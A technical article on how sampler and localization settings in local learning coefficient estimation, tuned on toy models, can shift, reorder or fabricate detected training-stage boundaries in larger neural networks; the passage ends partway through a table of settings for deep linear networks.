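# Sensitivity of training-stage detectors to hyperparameters tuned on toy models

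## What a stage detector measures and which settings are chosen by hand

A neural network learns by changing its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over many small training steps. To study this process, researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. A model often improves for a while at one kind of prediction, then at another. Each such period is a stage, and the training step at which one stage gives way to the next is a stage boundary. A stage detector computes a number at each checkpoint and uses the resulting curve to identify the boundaries. Every detector has settings that someone must choose, usually on small models, where experiments take little compute or the correct boundaries are known. It is unclear whether the detected boundaries remain accurate when the same settings are used on a larger architecture or other data.

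Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer language model with about three million parameters on ordinary text. It learned word pairs until about step 900 and common phrases until about step 6,500. From then until about step 17,000, it learned to copy from context, so an unusual surname became easier to predict after its first appearance. These boundaries are hard to see in the model's loss, which measures its prediction error. The researchers found them in a different curve and confirmed most of them with separate measurements of the model's behaviour and internal structure.

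### Data, statistic and rule

A detector has three parts. The data are the checkpoints it covers and the text or tasks on which it measures them. The statistic is the number it computes at each checkpoint, and the rule uses the curve of those numbers to date the stage boundaries. For the two-layer model, the data included a sample of text set aside for the measurement. The statistic was an estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how tightly the loss constrains the parameters. The rule smoothed the curve and placed boundaries where it levelled off.

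Other detectors have the same parts but don't use the LLC. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) followed an OPT language model through checkpoints between steps 100 and 30,800. Its data were pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Its statistic was the gap in log perplexity between the two, which shows how much less probable the model makes the ungrammatical sentence. Its rule used CUSUM, which accumulates deviations from an expected level, and ruptures, a software library for finding changepoints. The checkpoints were close together early in training and far apart later, so late boundaries can be dated only roughly, however good the statistic is.

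The division matters because errors in the three parts have different remedies. A researcher can try another rule on a stored curve in seconds. Changing a sampler setting or the probe set changes the curve itself, so the researcher has to measure the checkpoints again.

### The local learning coefficient and its estimator

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter values produce the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by the way a volume shrinks. Take a parameter w₀ at a local minimum of the loss, and collect all nearby parameters whose loss exceeds that minimum by less than a threshold t. As t falls towards zero, the volume V of this set follows

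V(t) ≈ c · t^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor that some cases require. The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant.

Two losses with a single parameter illustrate the exponent. If the loss is w², it stays below t when w lies between −√t and √t, an interval of length 2t^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2t^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Cutting the threshold by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first interval a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. The w⁴ loss is flatter near its minimum, so more values of w keep the loss very low, which is what "more degenerate" means. The loss 5w² is steeper than w² and gives a shorter interval, but the exponent is the same. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. A model with d parameters has an LLC of d/2 when the loss is quadratic in all of them, and usually a much lower one when it is a neural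 network.

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from the average rise in loss when the parameters move a little:

λ̂ = nβ · ( E[L(w)] − L(w₀) )

Here L is the loss on a dataset of n examples, and w₀ is now the checkpoint. The average E runs over parameters drawn from a localized distribution around it:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w₀‖² )

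The product of the inverse temperature β and n, called the effective sample size, sets how strongly the loss shapes the distribution. The localization strength γ sets how closely the distribution stays near the checkpoint.

A short calculation shows why an average loss can recover a volume exponent. If γ is zero and the loss is w^k with k even, integration by parts gives k · nβ · E[w^k] = 1, so the estimator equals 1/k for every value of nβ. This matches the volume exponents, which are 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. In practice, the estimate depends on both nβ and γ, because the losses of real networks are not pure powers and a positive γ adds a pull unrelated to the loss.

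The remaining task is to draw from the distribution. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the checkpoint and repeats the update

w ← w − (ε/2) · [ nβ · ∇L_m(w) + γ · (w − w₀) ] + noise

where ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on a random minibatch of m examples. The gradient term moves the parameters towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the Gaussian noise, with variance ε in each coordinate, keeps them wandering. The step size ε thus controls both the length of each move and the amount of noise. One run of the sampler is a chain, and researchers often discard its early steps as burn-in. For the two-layer model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint, or 4,000 updates for each point on the curve.

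The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this. They obtained stable estimates throughout training when γ was large enough, but they leave the theoretical explanation open. A mid-training LLC curve is therefore best read as the output of an estimator with particular settings, since there may be no exact LLC value at each point.

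The settings fall into the three parts of a detector as follows.

| Part | Settings chosen by hand |
|---|---|
| Data | Probe set or sampling text; spacing of checkpoints |
| Statistic | For the LLC: step size ε, localization strength γ, effective sample size nβ, minibatch size, number and length of chains, burn-in |
| Rule | Amount of smoothing; tolerance for calling a slope flat; penalty for each extra changepoint; training time on a linear or logarithmic scale |

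The window is the number of neighbouring checkpoints or updates that a detector pools. It is part of the statistic when the detector uses it to compute the statistic's value, and part of the rule when the detector uses it to compare the curve before and after a candidate boundary.

### What a testbed can certify

One reason to tune on small models is that it takes less compute. Estimating the LLC at all checkpoints of the two-layer transformer took about 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor, so a sweep over ten combinations of settings would take about 2,000. Tuning is hard to avoid because usable values differ even among toy experiments. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists the sampler settings for five experiments, adjusted for numerical stability. The step size ranges from 0.00001 to 0.003, a factor of 300, while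 γ is 1 or 5 and the chain length ranges from 400 to 2,000 steps.

The other reason is that most models lack a reference value, because computing an exact LLC requires an algebraic procedure that is intractable for them (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025, *From Global to Local*). Deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them, are the useful exception. Such a network computes a single matrix product, but its loss landscape is degenerate. With two weights in sequence, doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, so for a nonzero target the data constrain only one direction and the LLC is 1/2, where a regular two-parameter model would have 1. A theorem published by Miki Aoyagi in 2024 gives the LLC for linear networks of any depth and width. Lau and colleagues used it to check their estimator on networks of up to 100 million parameters,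 and they say that their tuning advice rests largely on that experience. They had no true values for the image model ResNet18, so they could not calibrate those estimates.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) give a full example of tuning on a testbed in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. Their testbed was a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things in a known order. It first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then makes finer distinctions such as dogs from cats. They narrowed the range of sampler settings by comparing LLC estimates with the known values. But their final statistic was the influence of one training example on another, which the same sampler can estimate. To choose settings for it, they retrained the network without individual examples, recorded the effect throughout training, and kept the settings whose influence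 curve correlated best with that record.

That last comparison goes beyond what most testbeds offer, because it concerns a whole training run. Dating a stage boundary requires a curve over training, whereas a known LLC is the value at only one parameter. In the benchmark of Hitchcock and Hoogland, each linear network contributes one constructed optimal parameter and no training run, so a sampler can pass without being tested on timing. The benchmark comes closer with its order preservation rate, the share of pairs of estimates that rank two parameters the same way as their true LLCs. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that relative changes often matter more than absolute values when researchers track training. Correct ranking helps, but a rule that detects plateaus also depends on the slope between neighbouring checkpoints, and small errors can change that slope a good deal.

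Some testbeds have stage boundaries with known dates. When a linear network starts from very small weights, it learns its target one component at a time and stays near a saddle point of the loss for a while before each new one. According to *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), a component of strength σ (a singular value of the target matrix) switches on in a two-layer network when a rescaled training time passes 1/(2σ). For example, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 would put the boundaries at 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) predicts learning times in a four-layer network trained with noisy minibatch gradients, which is nearer to ordinary practice.

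*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) also applied the LLC estimator to this kind of training run, using one fixed setting (ε of 0.000001, γ of 1, 100 sampler steps) throughout the training of a deep linear network. To deal with the missing local minimum, the experiment replaced the training targets at each checkpoint with the network's own current outputs, so that the checkpoint fit its data perfectly. Scoring a detector's boundaries against the predicted switching times in such a run would test timing directly. However, a good score would apply only to linear networks with sharp, well-separated stages, which language models rarely have.

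Large models have neither reference. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) found that in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model with public checkpoints, a sampler with standard localization moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. The samples therefore no longer described the neighbourhood of the checkpoint, and there was no known LLC that would have revealed the error.

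### Three failures, and a measure for one of them

Unsuitable settings can produce a wrong value but the right timing, shift a boundary, or add or remove one. Small differences can separate these outcomes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the true curve is 100 − 10(u − 3)², where u is the base-10 logarithm of the training step, so it peaks at step 1,000. Suppose also that the rule places a boundary at the peak.

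If the sampler underestimates by 30% at every checkpoint, the peak drops from 100 to 70 but stays at step 1,000, so the boundary is still correct. (A rule with a fixed slope tolerance is more sensitive to this error, because shrinking the curve also shrinks its slopes, and more of it then counts as flat.) If the error instead rises by 2 units with every tenfold increase in steps, the peak moves to u = 3.1, which is step 1,259. The boundary is now more than a quarter too late, even though the curve's height has changed far less than it did under the constant 30% error. A given drift moves a flatter peak further. If the true curve never fell faster than 1.5 units per tenfold increase after its peak, the same drift would make the estimated curve keep rising, leaving no peak to mark the boundary.

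An error that changes along the curve can therefore distort the timing of detected stages more than a large constant error, and there is reason to expect such errors. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD consistently underestimates the LLC at the most degenerate parameters of a linear network but is accurate at more typical ones. If the same bias affects real checkpoints, it will vary as degeneracy changes during training, possibly fastest near a stage boundary.

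A missing boundary is the hardest failure to diagnose when the true boundaries are unknown. *The Ignition Index* (2026) measured how abruptly linguistic information becomes readable from one layer to the next in two Pythia models, at the same 19 checkpoints, and applied the same changepoint algorithm to both curves. It found a boundary at step 256 in the model with 410 million parameters and none in the model with 1.4 billion. The larger model may lack the stage, or noise may have hidden the boundary. Its curve was very erratic, with extreme early values that the paper attributes to probable curve-fitting artefacts.

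For a boundary that survives but moves, the natural measure is boundary displacement. Frozen settings are settings fixed on one model and applied unchanged to another. Boundary displacement is the date they give on the new model, compared with the date from settings tuned on that model:

displacement in steps = t(frozen) − t(tuned)

displacement as a ratio = t(frozen) / t(tuned)

A positive difference, or a ratio above 1, means that the frozen detector is late. Both measures are useful because a delay of a given number of steps matters more early in training than late. In an invented example, a delay of 250 steps moves a boundary from step 900 to step 1,150, a ratio of 1.28. At step 17,000, the same delay gives a ratio of 1.015, which hardly matters. Checkpoint spacing limits the precision of both measures. Where checkpoints double from step 256 to step 512, a detector that can only place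 boundaries at checkpoints cannot show a displacement smaller than a factor of two.

Boundary displacement compares two settings on one model, so the difference between the results for the two Pythia models is not a displacement. It can be measured only when both settings produce a boundary and there is reason to believe that the two boundaries mark the same event. Unmatched boundaries have to be counted separately, because averaging only over matched ones would make a detector that loses half its boundaries look precise. The tuned settings serve as the reference, but they may also give the wrong date. Only a testbed with known dates can separate the frozen detector's displacement from an error that both detectors share.

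## Localization strength and temperature

The localization strength γ and the effective sample size nβ define the distribution the sampler draws from, so changing either can move a boundary even when the sampler works perfectly. A one-parameter loss is enough to show how large the effect can be.

### An exact estimate for one direction

Suppose the checkpoint sits at w = 0 and the loss around it is (h/2)w², where h is the curvature. The localized distribution is then

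p(w) ∝ exp( −½ · (nβh + γ) · w² )

This is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average rise in loss is h/2 times that variance, and multiplying by nβ gives the estimate:

λ̂ = ½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

The true LLC is ½ for every positive h, but the estimate equals ½ only when γ is zero. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by nβ gives h/(h + γ/nβ), so the estimate depends on γ and nβ only through the ratio γ/nβ. This ratio acts as a soft cutoff on curvature. A direction with ten times the cutoff curvature contributes 0.45 to the estimate, one at the cutoff contributes 0.25, and one at a tenth of the cutoff contributes less than 0.05.

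### How γ shifts a boundary in time

Now let the curvature grow during training as h₀e^(rt), a simple stand-in for a direction that gradually starts to matter. The estimate becomes a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to ½:

λ̂(t) = ½ / (1 + e^(−r(t − t*))), where t* = ln( γ / (nβh₀) ) / r

The midpoint t* is the step at which the curvature passes the cutoff. Multiplying γ by a factor c delays the midpoint by ln(c)/r steps, and multiplying nβ by c makes it earlier by the same amount.

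With invented curvature values of h₀ = 0.0001 and r = 0.01 per step, and with nβ = 30, the midpoint is step 811 at γ = 10 and step 1,041 at γ = 100, a displacement of 230 steps, or a ratio of 1.28. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a study of small transformers trained on regression problems, uses the same nβ with γ = 0.01. At that γ, the midpoint would be step 120.

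The curve moves without changing shape, so a rule that works in training steps shifts by 230 steps whether it looks for the midpoint or the plateau that follows. If the curvature h grew as a power of t instead, increasing γ would multiply every date by the same factor, which is about 3.2 for a tenfold increase when h is proportional to t². In both cases the true LLC stays at ½, so an exact LLC curve would be flat and have no boundary. The estimator produces the rise because γ makes it sensitive to curvature.

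Even a difference in notation can cause this kind of shift. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* writes the pull towards the checkpoint as γ‖w − w₀‖², without the factor of ½ that other papers include. A program that includes the ½ will apply half the intended pull if given the same γ, which moves the midpoint 69 steps earlier in this example.

### How γ can reverse the order of two stages

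The delay depends on r and is longer for directions whose curvature grows slowly. Suppose, again with invented values and nβ = 30, that direction A has h₀ = 0.00001 and r = 0.01, while direction B has h₀ = 0.003 and r = 0.004. B starts with more curvature, but its curvature grows more slowly.

| γ | Midpoint of A (step) | Midpoint of B (step) | First to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 811 | 602 | B |
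| 10 | 1,041 | 1,178 | A |
| 100 | 1,272 | 1,753 | A |

Raising γ from 1 to 100 delays A by 461 steps and B by 1,151. The order switches at about γ = 4, where both midpoints fall near step 951. With error-free sampling from the same checkpoints, a researcher using γ = 1 would report that the model learned B first, and one using γ = 100 would report that it learned A first. Neither order is the true one, because the exact LLC of each direction never changes, and each researcher has measured when the curvatures cross a different threshold.

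### What the quadratic example leaves out

Real networks also have degenerate directions, such as one with loss w⁴ and a true LLC of ¼. With nβ = 30, numerical integration of the localized distribution gives an estimate of about 0.14 at γ = 10 and 0.008 at γ = 100. The quadratic loss w²/2, whose true LLC is ½, gives 0.38 and 0.12 at the same settings, so localization lowers the quartic estimate by a larger fraction. The quartic estimate also depends on γ/√(nβ) rather than γ/(nβ). Multiplying γ and nβ by the same factor therefore changes the estimate for quartic directions but not for quadratic ones.

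The example also treats each direction separately. In a network, the curvature along one direction usually depends on the position along others, as in a product of two weights, and the directions rotate during training. The logistic curves show that γ can displace a boundary and roughly how the displacement grows, but because of these simplifications they shouldn't be used to correct a measured boundary.

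One consequence does carry over to many dimensions. When γ is much larger than nβ times every curvature, the samples form a round cloud whose size depends on γ alone, and at a minimum the estimate is approximately

λ̂ ≈ (nβ/2γ) · (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

The sum is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In this limit, increasing γ further only rescales the curve, so its peaks stay in place. But the curve now tracks curvature, whose stages can differ from those of degeneracy.

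Two experiments suggest how much the LLC and Hessian statistics can differ. Hoogland and colleagues compared them in a second transformer, trained on regression problems, and the Hessian statistics showed only one of the four boundaries that the LLC showed. From about step 20,000, the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied small networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). These networks fit their training examples early but start to generalize only much later, a delay known as grokking. Averaged over 100 training runs, the LLC and the Hessian trace both peaked before generalization and then fell together. Once accuracy had levelled off, the LLC kept falling while the trace began to rise. A detector with γ far too high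 could thus show a late rise instead of a late decline. The settings Hoogland and colleagues used were evidently not this extreme, because their LLC and Hessian curves disagreed.

### Practical rules for γ

Hoogland and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that keeps chains from escaping to places with lower loss. A small γ lets the sampler explore, and in the quadratic example it also lowers the cutoff. Lau and colleagues warn that too large a γ overwhelms the gradient signal, so the samples no longer reflect the local shape of the loss. They suggest a γ between 1 and 10, together with smaller steps and longer chains, for runs in which chains fall to lower loss or diverge numerically.

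That range is a limited safeguard because the order of A and B switches inside it and because it comes from work with a much larger nβ. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for linear networks with datasets of 100,000 to a million examples and set nβ to n/log n, using the natural logarithm. For 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,700, which gives a cutoff γ/nβ of about 0.0001. With nβ = 30, the same γ gives a cutoff of 0.033, about 290 times higher. To keep the original cutoff, a researcher would have to lower γ to about 0.003.

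Escape sets the lower limit on γ. The pull towards the checkpoint is gradual and never rules any place out. Suppose another basin lies at distance D from the checkpoint and its loss is lower by Δ. The lower loss raises the probability density there by a factor of exp(nβΔ), and the pull reduces it by a factor of exp(−γD²/2). The checkpoint has the higher density only if

γ > 2nβΔ / D²

With nβ = 30, D = 1 and Δ = 0.1, γ has to exceed 6. A higher nβ makes the other basin more attractive, which conflicts with Hoogland and colleagues' advice to make β as large as possible, up to 1/log n. Whether a given chain escapes also depends on its step size and length.

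*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) documents such escapes in a small model with several known critical points (places where the gradient is zero). With an unsuitable step size, chains that started at higher-loss critical points dropped into a different phase with lower loss. Smaller steps helped but required longer chains. The researchers chose a step size by hand for each group of critical points with similar loss, so that most chains stayed where they started.

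A checkpoint shortly before a transition is likely to have a better solution nearby that training hasn't reached yet. A chain that escapes from the checkpoint samples the next stage, or a region of even lower loss. The estimate then mixes the two, so the curve may dip or change early. Escapes at every checkpoint would be easy to notice, but a few near a transition can look like a real boundary. Plotting the running estimate for each chain, as Hoogland and colleagues recommend, helps distinguish escapes from real boundaries, because an escaping chain shows a sudden drop in loss partway through.

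### Why the batch size replaced the dataset size

The original choice of temperature, β of about 1/log n, is based on a 2013 theorem by Sumio Watanabe, which implies that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased at that value. This gives nβ = n/log n. Hoogland and colleagues use m/log m instead, where m is the minibatch size. For their regression transformer, with n of about a million samples and m of 1,024, the original formula gives an nβ of about 75,600 and the replacement gives 148, which is 512 times smaller.

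Their reason for tying nβ to the minibatch size m is numerical. The sampler becomes unstable when the product of the step size ε, nβ and the curvature is too large, so a larger nβ requires a smaller ε. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/nβ, the gradient part of each update stays the same size, and so does the random error from computing the gradient on a minibatch. But the injected noise, which drives exploration, has a standard deviation of √ε and keeps shrinking until the minibatch error outweighs it. Larger minibatches reduce the error, and longer chains make up for the slower exploration, but both require more computation. Since minibatch error falls as 1/√m, tying nβ to m keeps the error and the noise roughly balanced however large the dataset becomes.

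The replacement weakens the theoretical justification. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, point out that Watanabe's result also covers β equal to a constant multiple of 1/log n. But nβ still has to grow with the dataset, and m/log m stays fixed when m does. Under the original formula, the cutoff γ/nβ tends to zero as the dataset grows, so the influence of γ fades. With nβ fixed at 148 and γ fixed at 10, the cutoff stays at 0.07 for any amount of data. In the logistic example with r = 0.01, reducing nβ by a factor of 512 at constant γ delays a midpoint by 624 steps.

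The choice is still defensible, because a sampler that can't explore its distribution gives a poor estimate even if its temperature has a sound theoretical basis. But the choice also makes nβ a setting that affects timing, so a study that reports γ without nβ omits one of the two settings that determine the cutoff.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The examples so far assume that the checkpoint is at a minimum. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a study of networks trained to satisfy differential equations, notes that the estimate should then be positive, because the average loss around a minimum can't be lower than the minimum itself. This holds as long as the samples stay in the region where the checkpoint has the lowest loss. Lau and colleagues observe that negative estimates appear when the checkpoint isn't near a minimum, or when a chain starting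 at a minimum moves to a region of lower loss.

In the middle of training, the loss may curve downwards in some directions (h < 0). The localized distribution is then a proper Gaussian only when γ exceeds nβ|h|. With h = −0.1 and nβ = 30, a γ of 2 is too weak, and the sampler moves downhill until the loss changes shape. At γ = 10 the distribution exists, and the exact formula gives the direction a contribution of −0.21, which shrinks to −0.02 at γ = 100. Strong localization thus keeps the estimate finite. At the saddle points of a linear network, the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, so a γ tuned on the network's final, optimal parameters may be too weak for the part of training that contains the stage boundaries.

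A slope causes a different problem. If the loss near the checkpoint is gw + (h/2)w², strong localization gives approximately

λ̂ ≈ (nβ/γ) · ( h/2 − nβg² )

The second term is negative because the sampler drifts downhill. Increasing γ shrinks both terms equally, so the estimate becomes smaller and steadier, but this can't make a negative contribution positive. In a network with many steep-sided directions, positive contributions can hide the negative ones. Hoogland and colleagues' stable curves at large γ therefore show that the sampler was stable, but not that the values are LLCs.

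*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) makes the same distinction in its terminology. It reserves the name LLC for the value at a minimum and calls the quantity elsewhere a finite-scale response. It also proposes using the variance of the loss among the samples, which doesn't require choosing a reference loss for the checkpoint but still depends on γ. In the quadratic example, (nβ)² times the variance equals ½ · (nβh/(nβh + γ))², which is the original expression with the fraction squared. At γ = 10, this curve reaches half its final height at step 899, 88 steps later than the usual estimate.

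Another approach changes the function whose volume is measured. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum. The method can therefore work far from minima of the loss without what the paper calls an "ad-hoc localizing term". However, it measures how many nearby parameters behave like the checkpoint, while the LLC concerns how many have equally low loss, so boundaries in the two curves may not coincide.

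### Patterns in the data that a sampler can miss

Chen and Murfet partly explain why estimates are well behaved away from minima, and their explanation also shows how nβ limits what a detector can find. They start from a table of the probabilities that one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) follows another. A singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns called modes, each with a numerical strength. In a large collection of text, one strong mode links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the following word "to". In the simplest case, where one sequence always precedes another and neither appears in any other pair, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so rarer pairs give weaker modes.

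Removing all modes below some strength leaves a simplified version of the data. The theorem compares the LLC estimate on the real data with the estimate on the simplified data, using the same checkpoint and the same injected noise. It relies on two assumptions about the model in the region that the chains visit. Switching from real to simplified data changes the average gradient by less than A, and it changes the average loss by less than B. Let M be an upper limit on the curvature and Q an upper limit on the steepness of the loss. For a constant step size and large enough samples, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by less than about

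nβ · Q · A / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβ · B

If A and B are small, LLC estimation can't distinguish the real data from the simplified data, and the weak modes barely affect the estimate. A lower nβ tightens the bound, so the estimate can miss more modes. Chen and Murfet therefore describe the inverse temperature as a way to set the resolution. A stage in which a model learns only rare word pairs might produce a boundary at a high nβ but not at a low one.

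The proof requires M to be smaller than γ/nβ and the step size not to be too large. Chen and Murfet check the condition on M against their settings for the language model Pythia-6.9B. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, M would have to be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but the largest curvature in an image network with 270,000 parameters was about 150. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, which is closer to 150.

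The same requirement has a drawback in the quadratic example, where γ/nβ is the cutoff. If every curvature is below the cutoff, every quadratic direction contributes less than half of its true value. The theorem thus guarantees insensitivity to weak modes only under settings that already suppress much of the signal from strong ones. The requirement is sufficient but may not be necessary, because where the loss curves upwards, its gradient also pulls the two chains together, and the proof doesn't use this. Estimates with weaker localization may therefore be just as insensitive to rare patterns, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

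Chen and Murfet suggest that a checkpoint away from a minimum of the loss may still be close to a minimum of the loss on simplified data, which contain only the modes the model has learned so far. They say this doesn't fully resolve the question of how to treat such checkpoints. If they are right, an LLC curve compares checkpoints on different losses, because the simplified data change as the model learns. Measuring the same checkpoints at several values of nβ would show which boundaries depend on the resolution, but Chen and Murfet report that studies of transformers had hardly varied β except to select a setting.

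## Sampler step size and chain length

The calculations so far assumed exact draws from the localized distribution. A real chain takes steps of finite size and stops after a limited number of them, and both change the estimate. For the quadratic loss (h/2)w², each error has an exact formula if the sampler uses full rather than minibatch gradients.

### The two errors in one direction

Let a stand for nβh + γ, the combined pull of the loss and the localization term. One SGLD update is then

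w ← (1 − εa/2) · w + noise with variance ε

Each step shrinks the distance from the checkpoint by a fixed factor and adds fresh noise. In the long run the two effects balance at

variance = (1/a) · 1/(1 − εa/4)

The correct variance is 1/a. A finite step size inflates both the variance and the estimated LLC by a factor of 1/(1 − εa/4), which grows without limit as εa approaches 4. At εa = 4, each step takes the chain to the mirror-image position on the other side of the checkpoint, so the noise accumulates without damping and the chain diverges.

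A limited chain length has the opposite effect. A chain that starts at the checkpoint has no variance at first. After k steps, its variance is a fraction 1 − (1 − εa/2)^(2k) of its long-run value, or about 1 − e^(−εak) when εa is small. Reaching 95% takes about 3/(εa) steps. The following table applies both formulas to invented values of a, with ε = 0.001.

| a | Error in long-run variance | Share reached after 200 steps |
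|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03% | 18% |
| 10 | +0.3% | 87% |
| 100 | +2.6% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | +33% | over 99% |
| 5,000 | diverges | none |

Lau and colleagues describe the same pattern from experience. They call step size the most important setting for accuracy and warn that too small a step leads to underestimates, while too large a step leads to overestimates or numerical failure.

All directions share one step size, so a step small enough for the steepest direction makes progress slow in the flattest. Suppose a researcher tolerates 5% too much variance in the steepest direction and wants the flattest to reach 95% of its correct variance. The number of steps needed is then about 16 times the ratio of the largest a to the smallest, or about 16,000 steps for a ratio of 1,000. *Faster parallel MCMC* (2026), a paper on general-purpose samplers, describes the same trade-off, in which larger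 steps approach the target distribution faster but leave a larger bias. It proposes starting with large steps and shrinking them as the chains get closer to the target. The SGLD procedure of Lau and colleagues keeps the step size ε fixed.

Minibatch gradients add a third error. If the minibatch gradient in some direction has variance s², the long-run variance grows by a further factor of 1 + ε(nβ)²s²/4. Lau and colleagues tested for this error on a small nonlinear network by comparing SGLD with a sampler that uses full gradients and corrects its own step errors. The two agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. However, the labels were the tested network's own noiseless outputs, so every example's gradient was zero at the checkpoint and s was small nearby. A language model never fits its text this perfectly, so the agreement is weak evidence about minibatch error in language models.

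### How the errors move a boundary

Neither error is a constant factor, which would leave turning points in place. Both change during training, because the curvature does.

The previous section's first example, a direction whose curvature grows by 1% per training step, shows the effect of a short chain. With γ = 0.01 and perfect sampling, its midpoint is training step 120. With ε = 0.001 and the last draw of a 200-step chain, the midpoint moves to step 705. A 2,000-step chain puts it at step 476. Averaging over all 200 steps of the shorter chain, without discarding burn-in, delays it to step 789.

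The delay arises because a chain of k steps can't settle in directions where a is well below 1/(εk), so 1/(εk) acts as a second cutoff, much like γ. It equals 5 in the 200-step chain, so lowering γ from 0.01 to zero would change almost nothing. If the chain is too short to settle in any direction, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, and the curve tracks the Hessian trace, as it does when γ is far too large.

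A large step can make a detector report a stage that doesn't exist. For the same direction, with γ = 10, ε = 0.001 and chains long enough to settle, the exact estimate levels off just below 0.5. The finite-step estimate is 0.56 at training step 1,200, 0.75 at step 1,300 and 5.2 at step 1,400, and the chain diverges from about training step 1,410. A detector would report a second rise after the plateau, although only the sampler's error is growing.

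Smaller errors can move a peak. The invented curve in the first section had a peak of 100 at step 1,000. If the inflation grows by 5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training steps, the peak moves to about step 1,760. This only requires εa in a typical direction to rise from near zero to 0.19 over one tenfold increase, which is still far below the value at which the sampler diverges.

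*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* documents a related problem in real networks. It tracked the variance of the loss across the sampler's samples in five small networks learning to recognize handwritten digits. Measuring the loss on minibatches adds noise to this variance, and the noise's share of the total changed during training, from 55% at epoch 1 (an epoch is one pass through the data) to 78% at epoch 40 and 59% at epoch 100. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected curve fell in all five networks, but the curve with the noise subtracted rose. The corrected curves also had a turning point between epochs 37 and 49 that was not visible in the uncorrected ones. The usual LLC estimator is less affected because it uses the mean loss, where evaluation noise averages out.

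### When the right answer hides a bad setting

Simulations in the same paper show that the step-size formula is accurate where it applies. For a quadratic loss with an LLC of 0.5 and εa = 0.2, the formula predicts an estimate of 0.5263, and the simulation gave 0.5275 with a spread of 0.006 between trials. At εa = 0.4, the formula predicts 0.5556, and the simulation gave 0.5549.

The paper could find no closed formula for the loss u²v², a two-parameter example of degeneracy. The LLC is 0.5, but with the paper's nβ of 10,000 and its localization, a perfect sampler would give about 0.43. The paper ran five chains of 100,000 steps at each of eight step sizes and kept the step size with the smallest spread between chains, which gave 0.40 with a spread of 0.04. A step size ten times larger gave 0.52 with a spread of 0.12, which the paper classes as severely unstable.

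A researcher tuning on a testbed who knew only that the LLC was 0.5, and chose the step size whose average estimate was closest to it, would pick the unstable step size, because its upward error cancels the downward effect of finite nβ. The two errors would have different sizes on another model and might no longer cancel. The spread between chains is a useful second criterion, although chains can also agree on a wrong value.

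The sweep also shows that a slow chain doesn't always underestimate. With a step 500 times smaller than the chosen one, the average was 3.3. The chains had started slightly away from the minimum, where the loss was higher, and such small steps probably left them too little time to come down. (The paper measured the loss against its known minimum. The usual estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint instead, so a chain moving downhill would give it a negative contribution.)

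On steeper losses, no step size is completely safe. For the loss w⁴ with nβ = 30 and no localization, the gradient grows so fast that a chain with ε = 0.001 overshoots the minimum by more at each step once it is more than about 5.8 away. Cutting ε to 0.0001 raises this threshold to about 18 but doesn't remove it. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the standard convergence guarantees for SGLD fail when N ≥ 2. Experiments show that chains that stay near the checkpoint can still give good estimates, but Hitchcock and Hoogland call explaining this an open theoretical problem.

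### From a thousand to a hundred million parameters

The best evidence on how the settings change with model size comes from Lau and colleagues' deep linear networks. They chose one step size and chain length for each size class, set γ to 1 throughout, and discarded the first 90% of every chain. The last column below is the step size times the number of steps.

| Parameters | Examples n | Step size ε | Steps | ε × steps |
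|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 0.005 |
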